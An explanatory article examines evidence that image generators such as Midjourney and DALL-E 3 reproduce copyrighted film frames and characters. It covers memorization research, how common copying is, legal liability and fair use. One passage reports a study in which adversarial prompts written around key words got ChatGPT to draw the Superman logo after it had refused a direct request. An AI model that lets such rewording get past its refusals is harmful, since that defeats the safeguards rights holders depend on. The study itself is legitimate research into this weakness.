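# Replies to Reid Southen's evidence that AI image generators reproduce copyrighted works

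## What did Reid Southen show, and who answered him?

AI image generators turn a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. They learn to do this from very large collections of existing pictures, many of them under copyright, and artists, companies and lawyers disagree about how new the results are. Reid Southen is a Detroit concept artist who has worked on films including *The Hunger Games*, *Blue Beetle* and *The Matrix Resurrections*. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist who had already written about language models that repeat their training text.

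In late December 2023 Southen published pictures from the generator Midjourney that closely matched frames of well-known films. Marcus joined him, and the two extended the tests to OpenAI's generator DALL-E 3. In January 2024 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published their results as *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*.

### How a generator learns, and what it can retain

Developers train image generators on images paired with text, usually a caption. Stability AI, which makes the generator Stable Diffusion, disclosed a training set of 2.3 billion such images, according to Science News Explores' *Does AI steal art or help create it?* Software collected them from web pages, often without anyone asking permission. Midjourney reportedly used the same set, and OpenAI has kept its training set secret.

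Midjourney and most of its rivals at the time were diffusion models, which *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) describes as trained to remove noise. The training program mixes a clean image *x* with random noise *ε* to produce *x′* = √*a*·*x* + √(1−*a*)·*ε*, where *a* ranges from 0 (only noise) to 1 (the untouched picture). The model receives the mixture, *a* and the caption, and estimates the noise. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink the squared error of that estimate across the whole collection. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, with the user's prompt in place of the caption.

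The aim of training is a model that can produce new pictures. But a model trained on the same picture many times can also reduce its error by fitting that picture closely. Memorization means retaining a training example in enough detail to reproduce it closely, and regurgitation means producing memorized material in an output. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), a legal analysis, states that "regurgitation implies memorization", since, coincidence aside, a model cannot output what it has not retained in some form.

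Nasr and colleagues measured this by comparing images pixel by pixel, on a scale where 0 means identical. They counted a training image as extracted when a generated picture came within 0.15 of it. (Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02.) They searched among images that appear many times in the training data, identically or nearly so, because they expected to succeed there. Using captions from the 350,000 most-duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set, they generated 500 pictures per caption and found 109 near-copies. Most of these had at least 100 near-duplicates in the data. Because the search covered only duplicated images, it could not establish how often a model retains a picture that occurs once. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026), in its review of earlier research, lists dataset size and model capacity alongside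 duplication as influences on memorization.

A near-copy is an output that matches one particular existing image, such as a film frame, apart from small differences. A character resemblance shows a recognisable protected character without matching any single existing image. Nasr and colleagues give a similar example with a real person. When asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, Stable Diffusion produced an unmistakable Obama, but the researchers did not count the picture as memorized because the nearest training images were all at a distance above 0.3. The boundary is not sharp, and *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) treats copying as a spectrum from pixel-level duplication to similarity of style or meaning.

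Southen's pictures include both near-copies of film frames and recognisable characters, which support different conclusions. A near-copy is strong evidence that the frame, or something almost identical, was in the training data, while a recognisable Mario is weaker evidence about any particular source. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) note in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* that generative models have reproduced copyrighted content on which nobody explicitly trained them. Characters can still cause legal trouble without a matching frame. He, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* that copyright protects a character in the abstract, across many poses and sizes, which also makes methods for detecting near-copies hard to apply.

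### From a film's title to a single word

In his first posts on the subject, Southen shared other users' screenshots of Midjourney producing almost exact versions of famous paintings, including the *Mona Lisa*. Blood (2023) recounts in *Midjourney is Being Accused of Plagiarism (Again)* that several people dismissed these because the paintings are in the public domain. Southen then turned to copyrighted work.

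Southen ran all his Midjourney tests on the alpha, or early trial, release of version 6. He began with direct prompts, which name a film, character or actor. The Decoder's *Midjourney's v6 model draws close to copyright infringement with movie scene images* (2023) gives the prompt for his best-known result as "Joaquin Phoenix Joker movie, 2019, screens from movie, movie scene". Midjourney returned a picture that almost exactly matched a frame of the 2019 film *Joker*. On 22 December Southen posted an animation overlaying the two images. The lighting was darker and the nose and hair were slightly different, but little else had changed.

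Southen got comparable pictures for the *Avengers* films, *The Batman* and, after misspelling Scarlett Johansson's name, *Black Widow*. A prompt for the 1999 *Matrix* produced imagery from *The Matrix Resurrections*, the 2021 sequel on which he had worked. The Decoder's reporter tried the same kind of prompt, a film title plus a phrase like "movie scene", and got images close to the Gandalf of *The Lord of the Rings*. Accounts differ on how much skill this took. Marcus wrote in his newsletter that the first results had taken Southen almost no effort, while DailyAI's *Generative AI’s plagiarism problem a legal risk to users* (2024) credited "some careful prompting".

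Marcus and Southen acknowledge an obvious gap in the evidence from these prompts, since a person who names *Avengers: Infinity War* and gets it may well have wanted it. So they moved to indirect prompts, which name no film, character or actor but may describe one in general words. Midjourney produced Darth Vader, Luke Skywalker and the Mandalorian from prompts that didn't mention *Star Wars*. They also tried "video game plumber" and "video game hedgehog", aiming for Nintendo's Mario and Sega's Sonic. Most of the pictures from indirect prompts are character resemblances.

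In a third experiment, they tested whether Midjourney would return whole frames without direct instruction. It again did, although one of the matches they printed was to a photograph from a shoot by the figurine maker Hot Toys, not a film. Their last prompt, apart from routine settings, was the single word "screencap", short for screen capture, a still taken from a video. Science News Explores reproduced six of the results, showing Elsa from *Frozen*, Rey from *Star Wars*, Spider-Man, Loki, and characters from the games *The Last of Us* and *Final Fantasy VII*. The prompt later stopped working this way.

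The DALL-E 3 tests ran through Microsoft's Bing, which offered OpenAI's model for free. There too, indirect prompts could produce familiar characters, and the shortest such prompt was "animated toys". On 30 December, Werdmuller (2023), in *Things are about to get a lot worse for Generative AI*, described the result as a copy of "the entire Pixar universe".

### What the two authors claimed

Marcus and Southen call such evidence "existence proofs", a term from mathematics for a proof that at least one case of something exists, which leaves open how many there are. They first use the term for examples of chatbots repeating newspaper articles, then apply the same reasoning to images. They state that such examples do not measure how often copying occurs or under what conditions. They write that this probably depends on the size of the model and the make-up of its training set, and that only experiments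 could settle it, "perhaps even then only tentatively".

In two weeks they found hundreds of examples of recognisable characters from films and games. This count gives little indication of how many frames were nearly copied. They also didn't publish the number of failed attempts, so readers can't tell whether recognisable characters appeared often or rarely.

Other people's repetitions fill in a little of this. Marcus and Southen report that users reproduced the general effect within two days, with other trademarks and in other languages. The most useful repetition is Tom's Hardware's *Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader smoking pot*, from January 2024, because its reporter described the misses as well. He put several of the pair's prompts to six services:

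| Service | "Animated toys" | "Video game plumber" | "Video game hedgehog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | Woody and Buzz from *Toy Story*, in one image | Mario | Sonic |
| Bing (DALL-E 3) | R2-D2, and figures resembling Pixar characters | Mario | Sonic |
| ChatGPT (DALL-E 3) | Generic toys, on repeated tries | Mario | Sonic |
| Google's search generator | Mostly original toys, a few Lego figures | Mario | Sonic mixed with other hedgehogs |
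| Meta AI | Original toys | People in Mario or Luigi outfits | A real hedgehog with a game controller |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Nothing recognisable | Mario | An ordinary hedgehog |

The plumber prompt produced Mario or his costume on every service, while the toys prompt failed on most. Bing and ChatGPT gave different results for the toys prompt, although both ran the same OpenAI model. The reporter did not say how many pictures he generated, so his results are impressions rather than rates, but they confirm that the effect extended beyond Southen's account and varied considerably with the prompt and the service.

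Marcus and Southen make two claims beyond the existence of near-copies. They think it "all but certain" that Midjourney trained version 6 on copyrighted material, though they admit that they do not know whether the company had licensed any of it. The near-copies are good evidence that it trained on such material. Marcus and Southen also argue that users could infringe copyright without knowing it, because a generator does not list its sources or warn users about a particular picture, whereas an image search at least returns a link. Few users would recognise a wildlife photographer's picture of an otter the way they recognise Mario. They repeat a story from a user of X, formerly Twitter, whose friend asked a generator for a man smoking in the style of the 1960s and put the result in a video, unaware that it was nearly identical to a Getty photograph of Paul McCartney. That story is second-hand,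 and their own tests dealt with famous characters, so this claim rests more on plausibility than on their data.

### The bans, the press and the replies

Midjourney first responded by banning Southen. Marcus wrote that the company revoked his access and wiped his image history the same day. Southen paid for new accounts to continue the tests, and Midjourney banned those too, without refunding the fees. It is unclear whether there were three bans or four. Marcus and Southen give four in the body of their article but three in its summary, and Science News Explores also reports three. Around the same time, Midjourney rewrote its terms of service to warn users against infringement.

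Southen told the gaming site Xfire, for its report *Midjourney criticized on social media after concerns were raised about potential infringement*, that Midjourney "chose to ban me specifically because I was critical of them" when other people were posting similar pictures. The timing fits his explanation, but Midjourney did not specify which violation he had committed, so the motive remains an inference.

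Midjourney had not responded to the criticism when The Decoder first reported the story on 23 December. In January *The New York Times* published "We Asked AI to Create the Joker. It Generated a Copyrighted Image", and Midjourney had no comment for that article either, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times article finds more “memorized” AI works* (2024). The article had nine examples, by the blog's count, with five from Midjourney and two each from ChatGPT and Bing. One was a Marvel character that Midjourney drew for the prompt "popular movie screencap". According to the blog, the examples came from Marcus and Southen's study, although the headline describes a test by the newspaper. If so, the article is less of an independent check than it appears.

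When Tom's Hardware asked Microsoft why Bing would draw copyrighted characters, a spokesperson said that artists, celebrities and organisations could use a form to request limits on images associated with their names and brands. The spokesperson did not address the question of copying.

The companies said little, so much of the early argument came from users and readers. One person on X pointed out to Marcus and Southen that Japan allows AI companies to train on copyrighted works. They replied that Japanese law limits this and would carry little weight in an American court. The largest rights holders, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros, sued Midjourney later, and the parties were still fighting over evidence in July 2026, as Grant (2026) reported in *Midjourney strikes back*.

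Four replies recur, some to Southen and others to similar evidence elsewhere. The first is that the prompts were leading, because a person who asks for a scene from a named film has asked for a copy. The second is that copying is rare and confined to much-repeated images, as a reader argued to the authors in a comment below the *IEEE Spectrum* article. The third is that the user is responsible, because a generator, like Photoshop, is a tool that people can use lawfully or unlawfully. The fourth is fair use, the United States doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying after a court weighs four factors. Technology companies invoke it for the training of AI models in general.

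## Were the prompts leading, and is copying rare?

Southen's direct prompts are the easiest to object to. His *Joker* prompt named the actor, the film and the year, and asked for screenshots from the movie. The objection is that this prompt requests an existing scene, and an image that looked nothing like the film would be a failure, so Southen showed only that Midjourney follows instructions. Some people applied the same reasoning to prompts without names. An anonymous forum commenter compared them to describing a tree with needles and then complaining about getting a spruce.

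OpenAI made a similar argument about text, though not in reply to Southen. *The New York Times* sued the company on 27 December 2023, with examples of its software repeating the newspaper's articles almost word for word. On 8 January, OpenAI (2024) replied in *OpenAI and journalism* that such regurgitation is a "rare bug". It said the newspaper seemed to have "intentionally manipulated prompts", often by including long excerpts from the articles. The company added that even these prompts do not usually produce such results, so the newspaper had either told the model to regurgitate or picked its examples from many attempts.

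Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, also took OpenAI's side. In a public letter that month, *The New York Times versus OpenAI and Microsoft*, Ng wrote that a language model working from its training alone "almost never" repeats text verbatim. Ng suspected that ChatGPT had looked up many of the articles on the web through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches documents and passes them to the model with the user's request. Developers could stop that fairly easily. Ng also compared ChatGPT to an online programming notebook, where a user can write code that downloads and prints a copyrighted article. Ng hoped that courts would not blame the notebook's provider.

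In *The desperate race to save Generative AI*, Marcus called retrieval "a red herring". He doubted that it had played a key role in the newspaper's examples, and pointed out that image generators did not use it. The research on Stable Diffusion supports his point about images, because researchers got training pictures back when they ran the model directly, with no web search. Ng also concedes in his letter that generators draw famous characters without an explicit request, and he expects this to be harder to fix than repeated articles.

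### What the prompts supplied

OpenAI's charge of manipulation does not fit Southen's pictures well. Someone who pastes in half an article has supplied part of what comes back, although Marcus and Southen note that the newspaper got some passages by giving the model only the first few words of a story. Southen's ten-word *Joker* prompt did not specify the camera angle or the position of the actor's head, so those details had to come from the model. A leading prompt helps to explain why Southen got the Joker, and may matter for who is at fault, but it does not explain how Midjourney could draw that particular frame.

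The charge of cherry-picking is harder to dismiss, because Marcus and Southen did not publish their failed attempts, and Tom's Hardware found that some of their prompts worked on far more services than others.

The objection is much weaker for "screencap". The word means a still from a video, but Midjourney could have invented a still from a film that does not exist. Instead it drew Elsa and Spider-Man. However, the word probably steers the model towards the film stills in its training data, so the result is little evidence of what happens when people ask for a birthday card.

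Indirect prompts fall in between. "Video game plumber" doesn't name a character, but most people can think of only one who fits. Luxi He and colleagues tested whether such prompts produce copyrighted characters. They chose 50 popular characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries, including Batman, Elsa, Pikachu and Mario, and tried them on five image generators and one video generator. Most of their analysis used the image generator Playground v2.5. They used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret pictures, to judge whether the character had appeared. On a sample of 200 images, it agreed with the majority of six human judges 82.5% of the time.

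Playground drew about 60% of the characters when the prompt was the character's name, and about 48% when it was a description of about 60 words that left out the name. Five keywords did nearly as well as the description if the researchers picked words that often appear beside the character's name in image captions, and 20 such keywords did better. The judge's error rate is too high for small differences between these figures to mean much, but leaving out the name clearly did not prevent the resemblance.

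These rates count images that resemble a character, not near-copies. The researchers also began with a character and then looked for words that would evoke it, which is what the forum commenter complained about. Their study shows that describing a character readily produces it, but does not measure how often users get a character when they have none in mind.

An earlier study has the same limitation. In *On Copyright Risks of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Teoh and colleagues (2023) identified the words in a prompt that most influenced the picture, then had a language model write innocent-sounding sentences around them. One such sentence got the Superman logo out of ChatGPT, which had refused a direct request. The researchers call these prompts "adversarial", and few users would go to the trouble of creating them. But they also found that prompts with the word "superhero", which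 take no special effort to write, could produce a figure resembling Superman.

The best evidence against the objection comes from *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni, 2025), which used prompts naming ordinary products instead of famous characters. Print-on-demand shops paste thousands of designs onto the same few product photographs, so a training set collected from the web contains many pictures that are identical except for the design. A model can memorize the shared part (the room, or the person wearing the shirt) and fill in the rest, which researchers call template memorization. The team took 108 phrases such as "unisex t-shirt" from shopping sites and added a simple description such as "floral" or "blue". With Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, 43 of the phrases reproduced at least one template, and "Blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced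 the face of a real person.

Nobody who types that is asking for a copy. The researchers had chosen phrases they expected to work, so they also tested prompts that real users had written. Of the 35 short prompts they selected containing those phrases, 15 reproduced a template on the same older model. The sample is small and far from random, but it shows that copying can happen without anyone trying to cause it.

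### How the choice of images shapes the rate

OpenAI's post also stated that memorization is more common when content appears repeatedly in the training data, which agrees with early research on images. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues searched only the most-duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training set. They generated 500 pictures for each caption, 175 million in all. Each of the 500 started from different random noise, so they ought to have looked different. When at least ten were nearly identical, the researchers suspected a memorized image and compared the pictures with the training data.

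They ran a smaller version of the search on Imagen, a Google model with more than twice as many parameters. They also looked for memorized pictures among "outliers", training images that resemble few others. Yarkoni and colleagues compare their results with these and with those of an earlier search by Gowthami Somepalli and colleagues. That search used captions chosen at random from a part of the data on which Stable Diffusion had received extra training.

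| Search | Model | What the researchers searched | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Stable Diffusion | 350,000 most-duplicated images | 109 near-copies |
| Carlini and colleagues | Imagen | 1,000 most-duplicated images | 23 near-copies |
| Carlini and colleagues | Stable Diffusion | 10,000 outliers | None |
| Carlini and colleagues | Imagen | 500 outliers | 3 near-copies |
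| Somepalli and colleagues | Stable Diffusion | 9,000 random captions, one picture each | 170 pictures with copied content |
| Yarkoni and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 108 product phrases | 67 templates |

The results range from zero to more than one template for every two phrases, so no single percentage describes how often models copy. The 109 near-copies are about 0.03% of the images searched, which were the most-duplicated images in one model's training data. A blog post by the United Nations University misreads that figure as the share of image data that models memorize. The share among ordinary images is probably lower. But the search could miss any picture that the model reproduced fewer than ten times in 500 tries, and Yarkoni and colleagues found training images that were reproduced only once.

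Researchers can learn whether less-duplicated images are safe from copying only by searching for copies of them, and the outlier tests were a small start. Those tests extracted no images from Stable Diffusion, but the three outliers that Imagen reproduced each occurred only once in its training data. Carlini and colleagues attribute the difference to Imagen's greater capacity, longer training and smaller dataset. Eric Wallace, one of the researchers, wrote on Twitter that they could extract non-duplicated images "in rare cases", as The Decoder's *AI image models generate duplicates from training material* (2023) reported. The claim that models reproduce only heavily duplicated images is therefore false, although most of the near-copies that researchers have found are of such images.

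Duplication alone is not enough to make a model copy an image either, since only 109 of those 350,000 images were reproduced. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) reviews research on other causes, including very specific captions, which can tie an image closely to one set of words.

### Newer measurements

*Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers still rely heavily on Stable Diffusion 1.4, now an old model, because it is the only one with a large public list of prompts known to trigger copies. Newer models lack such a list because they learn from more carefully selected data with fewer duplicates, and they memorize less. Nobody can yet run a comparable study on another model, so the evidence that newer models copy less is much thinner than the evidence that the old one copied.

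Copying is common for the images on that list. Kowalczuk and colleagues used prompts known to trigger almost exact copies and made ten pictures with each. For 98% of the images, at least one of the ten was a close copy. A model may memorize very few of its training images, which is what "rare" describes, and still reproduce those few reliably.

Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, object that most published rates of copying have no margin of error and no proper comparison group. A picture may resemble its supposed source just because the same caption describes both. They compared 61 images that earlier researchers had listed as memorized by Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 300 captioned images the model had not memorized. They could confirm 36 of the 61, allowing for about 5% false alarms among those confirmed. When they looked for occasional strong copies instead of typical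 similarity, the number rose to about 46.

They also found that exact copying was uncommon even with the trigger prompts. Of the 1,826 pictures these prompts produced, only 39 (2.1%) matched a training image pixel by pixel, and these came from just five images. Most of the copying reproduced a training image's layout with different details. Counting only exact copies will therefore give a much lower rate than counting copied layouts.

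This may explain some of the disagreement about newer models. *MMDT* (2025), a set of safety tests for models that handle both text and images, found *more* cause for concern in later versions of Stable Diffusion, and version 2 was the worst of the models it covered. It also found that models retain concepts more strongly than exact pixels. Majhi and Bagchi's results for Stable Diffusion 2 are similar. They tested 1,576 pictures from prompts that earlier research had listed as memorized, and 1,184 of them copied some candidate image, usually through a layout that many training images share.

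The evidence on more recent systems is mostly individual examples. Yarkoni and colleagues tried their product phrases on Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux and Midjourney 6.1, and found some copying in each, though less than in older models. On Midjourney, "Abstract Art Essential T-Shirt" had once produced a nearly exact copy and now produced a close resemblance. The researchers had found these phrases by testing the old model, so a search designed for the new ones might find more copying. Exact copying has probably declined, but nobody outside the companies has measured by how much.

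### Rare per picture, common per service

Even a very low rate can produce many copies if enough people use a service. The following calculation is an illustration, not an estimate. Yarkoni and colleagues searched 7.13 million real Midjourney prompts and found 12,706 that contained one of their product phrases, or about 0.18%. Suppose that a service makes 10 million pictures a day from a similar mix of prompts, and that 1% of the pictures from prompts with those phrases copy part of a training image. Both of these numbers are invented. Then the service produces

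10,000,000 × 0.0018 × 0.01 = 180 copies a day,

or about 66,000 a year. Only one picture in about 56,000 would contain such a copy, and someone who made 20 pictures a day could expect to wait more than seven years for one. That user would reasonably call copying rare, and the owners of the copied photographs would reasonably call it common. Replacing the invented numbers with real ones would take access to both the service's prompts and its training data, which Midjourney has not made public.

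### Would anyone recognise the otter?

Users can throw away a copy of Mario because they recognise him, but they would not recognise a copy of an obscure photograph. Marcus and Southen illustrate this with a post by an X user, @Nicky_BoneZ, who imagines someone asking for a very sharp, beautiful photo of an otter leaping out of the water. The result is essentially a real photograph that a wildlife photographer, whom the post calls Mike Finklestein, spent three weeks in the rain to take. The same X user adds that such a photographer is unlikely to have the lawyers to pursue a claim.

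A reader with the username Dibbi Doo replied below the article that this could not happen. The reader argued that models memorize famous images because the data contain so many duplicates and derivatives of them, whereas Finklestein's photograph would appear only once.

Small-scale experiments mostly support the reader. Majhi and Bagchi trained small diffusion models on different numbers of tiny pictures. Each model got the same amount of training, so each picture was used less often when there were more of them. They generated 500 pictures from each model. With 100 training pictures, 483 of the 500 were copies. With 500 training pictures the number fell to 103, and with 1,000 it fell to two in one run and six in another. With 2,000 or more there were none. But training one of the 1,000-picture models three times as long raised the number of copies to 24, so repeated exposure matters even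 when the data contain no duplicates.

Finding no copies among 500 pictures also does not rule out copies among a million. Carlini and colleagues generated about a million pictures from 16 small models, each trained on half of a standard collection of 50,000 tiny pictures, and recovered 1,280 training images, or about 2.5% of the collection. Some of those images had duplicates in the data, so 2.5% is not the rate for unique photographs. Still, this result and Imagen's three outliers make the reader's "would not be able to" too strong, though "seldom" would be fair.

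Obscure photographs often have many copies online, though the reader's argument also assumes that each occurs only once. The people in Yarkoni and colleagues' shirt pictures are not celebrities, but shops had reused their photographs repeatedly. Of the images that Carlini and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion, 58% were mainly photographs of a recognisable person and 17% showed products for sale. About 35% carried an explicit copyright notice that restricted their use. Few users would recognise most of these pictures. An otter photograph can likewise be little known but widely copied if a stock agency sells it widely or hundreds of websites repost it, and the photographer may not know how many copies are online.

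Southen's tests could not have settled whether Midjourney copies obscure photographs. He and Marcus found copies by recognising them, so they could identify Darth Vader but would have missed a copy of a photograph they didn't know. Researchers can compare Stable Diffusion's pictures with its training data, but Midjourney keeps its data secret. The lack of obscure photographs among Southen's examples is therefore weak evidence that Midjourney does not copy them.

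## Is the user at fault, and does fair use excuse the company?

Midjourney's contract with its users already held them responsible for infringement when Southen began his tests. Accounts differ on what the company added in December 2023. *Midjourney will "find you and collect that money"* (The Decoder, 26 December 2023) reported that it had added a threat against users who knowingly infringe and cost Midjourney money. Marcus and Southen said the new passage was a ban on using the service "to try to violate the intellectual property rights of others".

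Archived versions of Midjourney's terms support Marcus and Southen. The threat to "collect that money from you" appears in the terms of 28 August 2022, which Chris Heidorn reproduced in full on a website about AI software. The ban came later. Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes in online contracts, described the ban as new in *Midjourney strengthens policies on intellectual property infringements*, and its guide *Memo copywriting* dates the change to 23 December 2023, the day after Southen posted his *Joker* animation.

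Both passages concern deliberate infringement, so neither applies to a user who receives a copy of an unfamiliar photograph. In its 2022 terms, 16 months before Southen's tests, Midjourney told rights holders that its images "may be unintentionally similar to copyright protected material".

Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 27 May, no longer contain that acknowledgement or the threat to collect money. Users must instead cover the company's costs from third-party claims about their use of the service, as far as the law permits, whether or not they knew they were infringing. By contrast, OpenAI offered in November 2023 to protect users against copyright suits, with some restrictions.

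Midjourney's terms only divide the costs between the company and its customers. Disney never agreed to them, so they do not determine whom Disney can sue.

### The drawing-program comparison

The Decoder expected Midjourney to argue that a generator is a blank canvas. People can draw infringing pictures in Photoshop, and nobody wants to ban Photoshop for that. The comparison fits someone who sets out to sell Darth Vader T-shirts, because that person has decided to copy Vader, whichever program they use.

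The comparison with a drawing program explains less well where the picture comes from. Marcus and Southen reply that a drawing program never infringes by itself, because it contains nobody else's pictures unless the user imports them. A Photoshop user has to find a picture of Darth Vader or know how to draw one, whereas a Midjourney user can type a few words and get a picture of him, complete with helmet, cape and lightsaber.

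Marcus and Southen add that users have no public tool for checking whether a picture infringes. They quote the risk analyst Vicki Bier, who asks how a user can be responsible if the image generator doesn't warn that an output might be copyrighted. Ed Newton-Rex, a musician and software engineer who had left Stability AI, argued that users should be able to expect software not to make them infringe.

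### Who makes the copy?

United States law separates direct infringement, which is copying a protected work oneself, from secondary infringement, which is liability for someone else's copying. A direct infringer is liable even without knowing that the work was protected, but contributory infringement, a common form of secondary infringement, requires at least knowledge of the copying. A company therefore has good reason to argue that its users make the copies.

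The copyright scholar Andres Guadamuz made this argument on the blog TechnoLlama in August 2024. He was writing about pictures of famous characters from Grok 2, a model available on X, and not replying to Southen. He had a generator draw "Pikachu and an Italian plumber having a beer". Because his instructions had produced the picture, he reasoned, he would be the direct infringer, if there was one, and the tool could be liable only secondarily. He left the separate question of training to the courts, since training does involve copying.

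The argument fits his own prompt, which named Pikachu and alluded to Mario. It is harder to apply to Southen's prompt "screencap", where the user asked for a film still but left the choice of film to Midjourney.

Guadamuz also predicted that Disney would probably "never" sue. He argued that media companies avoid suing their fans, who had posted many of the pictures used to train the models. He added that lawsuits are slow and expensive, and that the studios might want to use the technology themselves. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney ten months later, on 11 June 2025. Marcus and Southen had written in January 2024 that companies such as Disney might well win, as the record industry had against the file-sharing service Napster.

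The lawsuit disproved Guadamuz's prediction but not his legal argument. Fans' reposts may also complicate the studios' case, because he expected them to make it harder to establish how much damage a generator had done.

A. Feder Cooper, a computer scientist, and James Grimmelmann, a law professor, argue the opposite in *The Files are in the Computer*. They were responding to AI companies accused of copying text, and to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had mocked the *New York Times* lawsuit. Cowen joked that a toothpick would infringe too, since someone who measured it precisely enough could decode the number into any article.

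A user who prompts a model that has memorized the article doesn't have to supply the article, whereas the toothpick reader has to supply it by choosing what to measure. Cooper and Grimmelmann imagine prompting a model trained on Disney comics with Scrooge McDuck's line "I dive around in it like a porpoise" and getting back the panel in which he says it. The user provided only the dialogue, and the drawing came from the model. Even a user who tries hard to extract a copy can get only what the model has memorized.

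It also doesn't matter that the model returns the panel only sometimes. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare it to a jukebox that plays the chosen record half the time and otherwise keeps the coin, but still has the record inside. They add that the odds of producing a copy must be high enough to rule out coincidence, because a program that produced random pixels could in theory output any picture.

They conclude that a model that has memorized a work is itself a copy of that work under copyright law. The company made that copy during training, before any user typed a prompt. If a court found the copy infringing, the company would be a direct infringer.

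Technology companies have relied since 1984 on the defence in *Sony v. Universal*, where the Supreme Court held that Sony was not liable for infringement by owners of its video recorders because the machines had substantial lawful uses. Microsoft cited the video recorder when it asked a court to dismiss part of the *New York Times* case. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that the *Sony* rule protects a supplier from liability for its customers' copying, but has never protected a direct infringer. They also note that a video recorder works equally well for every programme, while a model reproduces the works it memorized better than others.

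They do not say whether any such copy is unlawful or how courts should decide the pending cases. Their argument applies more directly to Southen's near-copies than to his character resemblances, because they count a picture of Darth Vader in a new setting as generalization, not memorization. That picture might still infringe Disney's rights in the character, but the studios would have to base their claim on the picture itself rather than on a stored frame.

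### The studios' evidence and Midjourney's answer

Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) accuses Midjourney of infringing copyright both directly and through its users. The studios call Midjourney a "virtual vending machine" for unauthorised copies, and allege that it made $300 million in the previous year from a service with millions of subscribers. The comparison implies that the company controls what it supplies, even though users request the images. Warner Bros. filed its own case in September 2025, and the court has since combined the two.

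Several prompts in the complaint resemble Southen's. Georgetown Law lists "animated toys", "popular movie screencap" and "black armor with light sword" among them. *The Media Empire Strikes Back*, by the law firm Sterne Kessler, describes protected characters appearing for "Superhero fight scene". Other prompts are direct, such as "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie", which Radel-Cormann (2025) cites in *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney*. It follows the pattern of the *Joker* prompt. Another user wrote that prompt, and the result led Southen to begin his own tests.

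Some evidence suggests a direct connection. In *Disney's Big AI Lawsuit Includes Some Very Damning Images*, the journalist Luke Plunkett reports that letters between Disney and Midjourney cite Marcus and Southen's article several times, and that the pair's images "feature prominently". Southen told Plunkett that he had hoped the studios would notice the work but had never known whether they had. The citations support the view that the studios knew of his tests and drew on them, but some similar exhibits may not have come from him, since the studios could have run the same prompts themselves.

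In its answer, filed on 6 August, Midjourney (2025) describes its platform as an instrument that makes images only at its users' direction, often through an "elaborate and time-consuming process of experimentation". That description fits poorly when someone types "animated toys", though it may be true of a designer who spends an afternoon refining a poster.

The company also says that its model synthesises new images, much as a person who has practised drawing does, rather than retrieving stored ones. The model contains no picture files, but that doesn't rule out memorisation. Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that a JPEG, like a model, is a long list of numbers that nobody can view without a computer, yet the law treats it as a copy.

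Midjourney also argues that it cannot know whether an image infringes until the copyright owner notifies it and it learns how someone is using the image. The same picture of Yoda could appear in non-commercial fan art, a political cartoon or an unlicensed advertisement. This argument is reasonable for images that resemble characters, because their legality can depend on how they are used. Randall McCarthy, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025), similarly argues that a user may alter a generated picture before doing anything with it, and that nobody is guilty of infringement "before you're done painting".

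Midjourney says the studios should have used its takedown procedure and identified each infringing image and its web address. The 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally protects platforms that respond to takedown notices from liability for what users post. Lawyers interviewed by Bloomberg Government disagreed about whether this protection covers an image generator. Robert Rosenberg argued that it should not, because Midjourney creates the pictures itself, whereas YouTube doesn't create the videos on its site.

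Copyright owners also can't request takedowns of pictures they have never seen, and Midjourney sells a "stealth" option that keeps users' pictures out of public view. However, Midjourney admits that the studios sent it demand letters before they sued, so it did have a general warning.

A company's advertising could also affect whether it is liable. In 2005 the Supreme Court held the file-sharing company Grokster liable because it had promoted its service for infringement, even though the software had lawful uses. The studios make a similar accusation against MiniMax, another generator company, which advertised its product as "a Hollywood studio in your pocket" and showed off famous characters. They allege that Midjourney also promotes itself with their characters. Midjourney denies this and objects that the relevant paragraph of the complaint gives no examples, although Sterne Kessler notes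 that many pictures of the characters appear on the company's public "Explore" page.

### Fair use for training and for outputs

If Midjourney did copy, it can still argue that the copying was fair use. Grant lists the four factors that a court weighs:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it adds a new purpose or meaning
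- the nature of the original work, with more protection for creative works than for factual ones
- how much of the original the user copied
- the effect on the market for the original

Training a model and generating images are separate uses, so each needs its own fair use analysis. A company that copies a film frame for training can argue that it extracts only general information about how pictures look. American courts accepted a related argument when Google copied millions of books to build a search index, because readers could not use the index as a substitute for the books. A near-copy of the *Joker* frame is harder to defend this way because it shows the public the same image and could compete with a licensed still. A company could therefore win on training and still face claims over its outputs. Near-copies could also weaken its defence of training, since they undermine its claim to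 extract only general information.

Marcus and Southen accept that an individual user might have a good fair use defence for a satirical picture of a *Dune* character. They doubt that Midjourney can make the same argument "on a mass scale", because it sells subscriptions.

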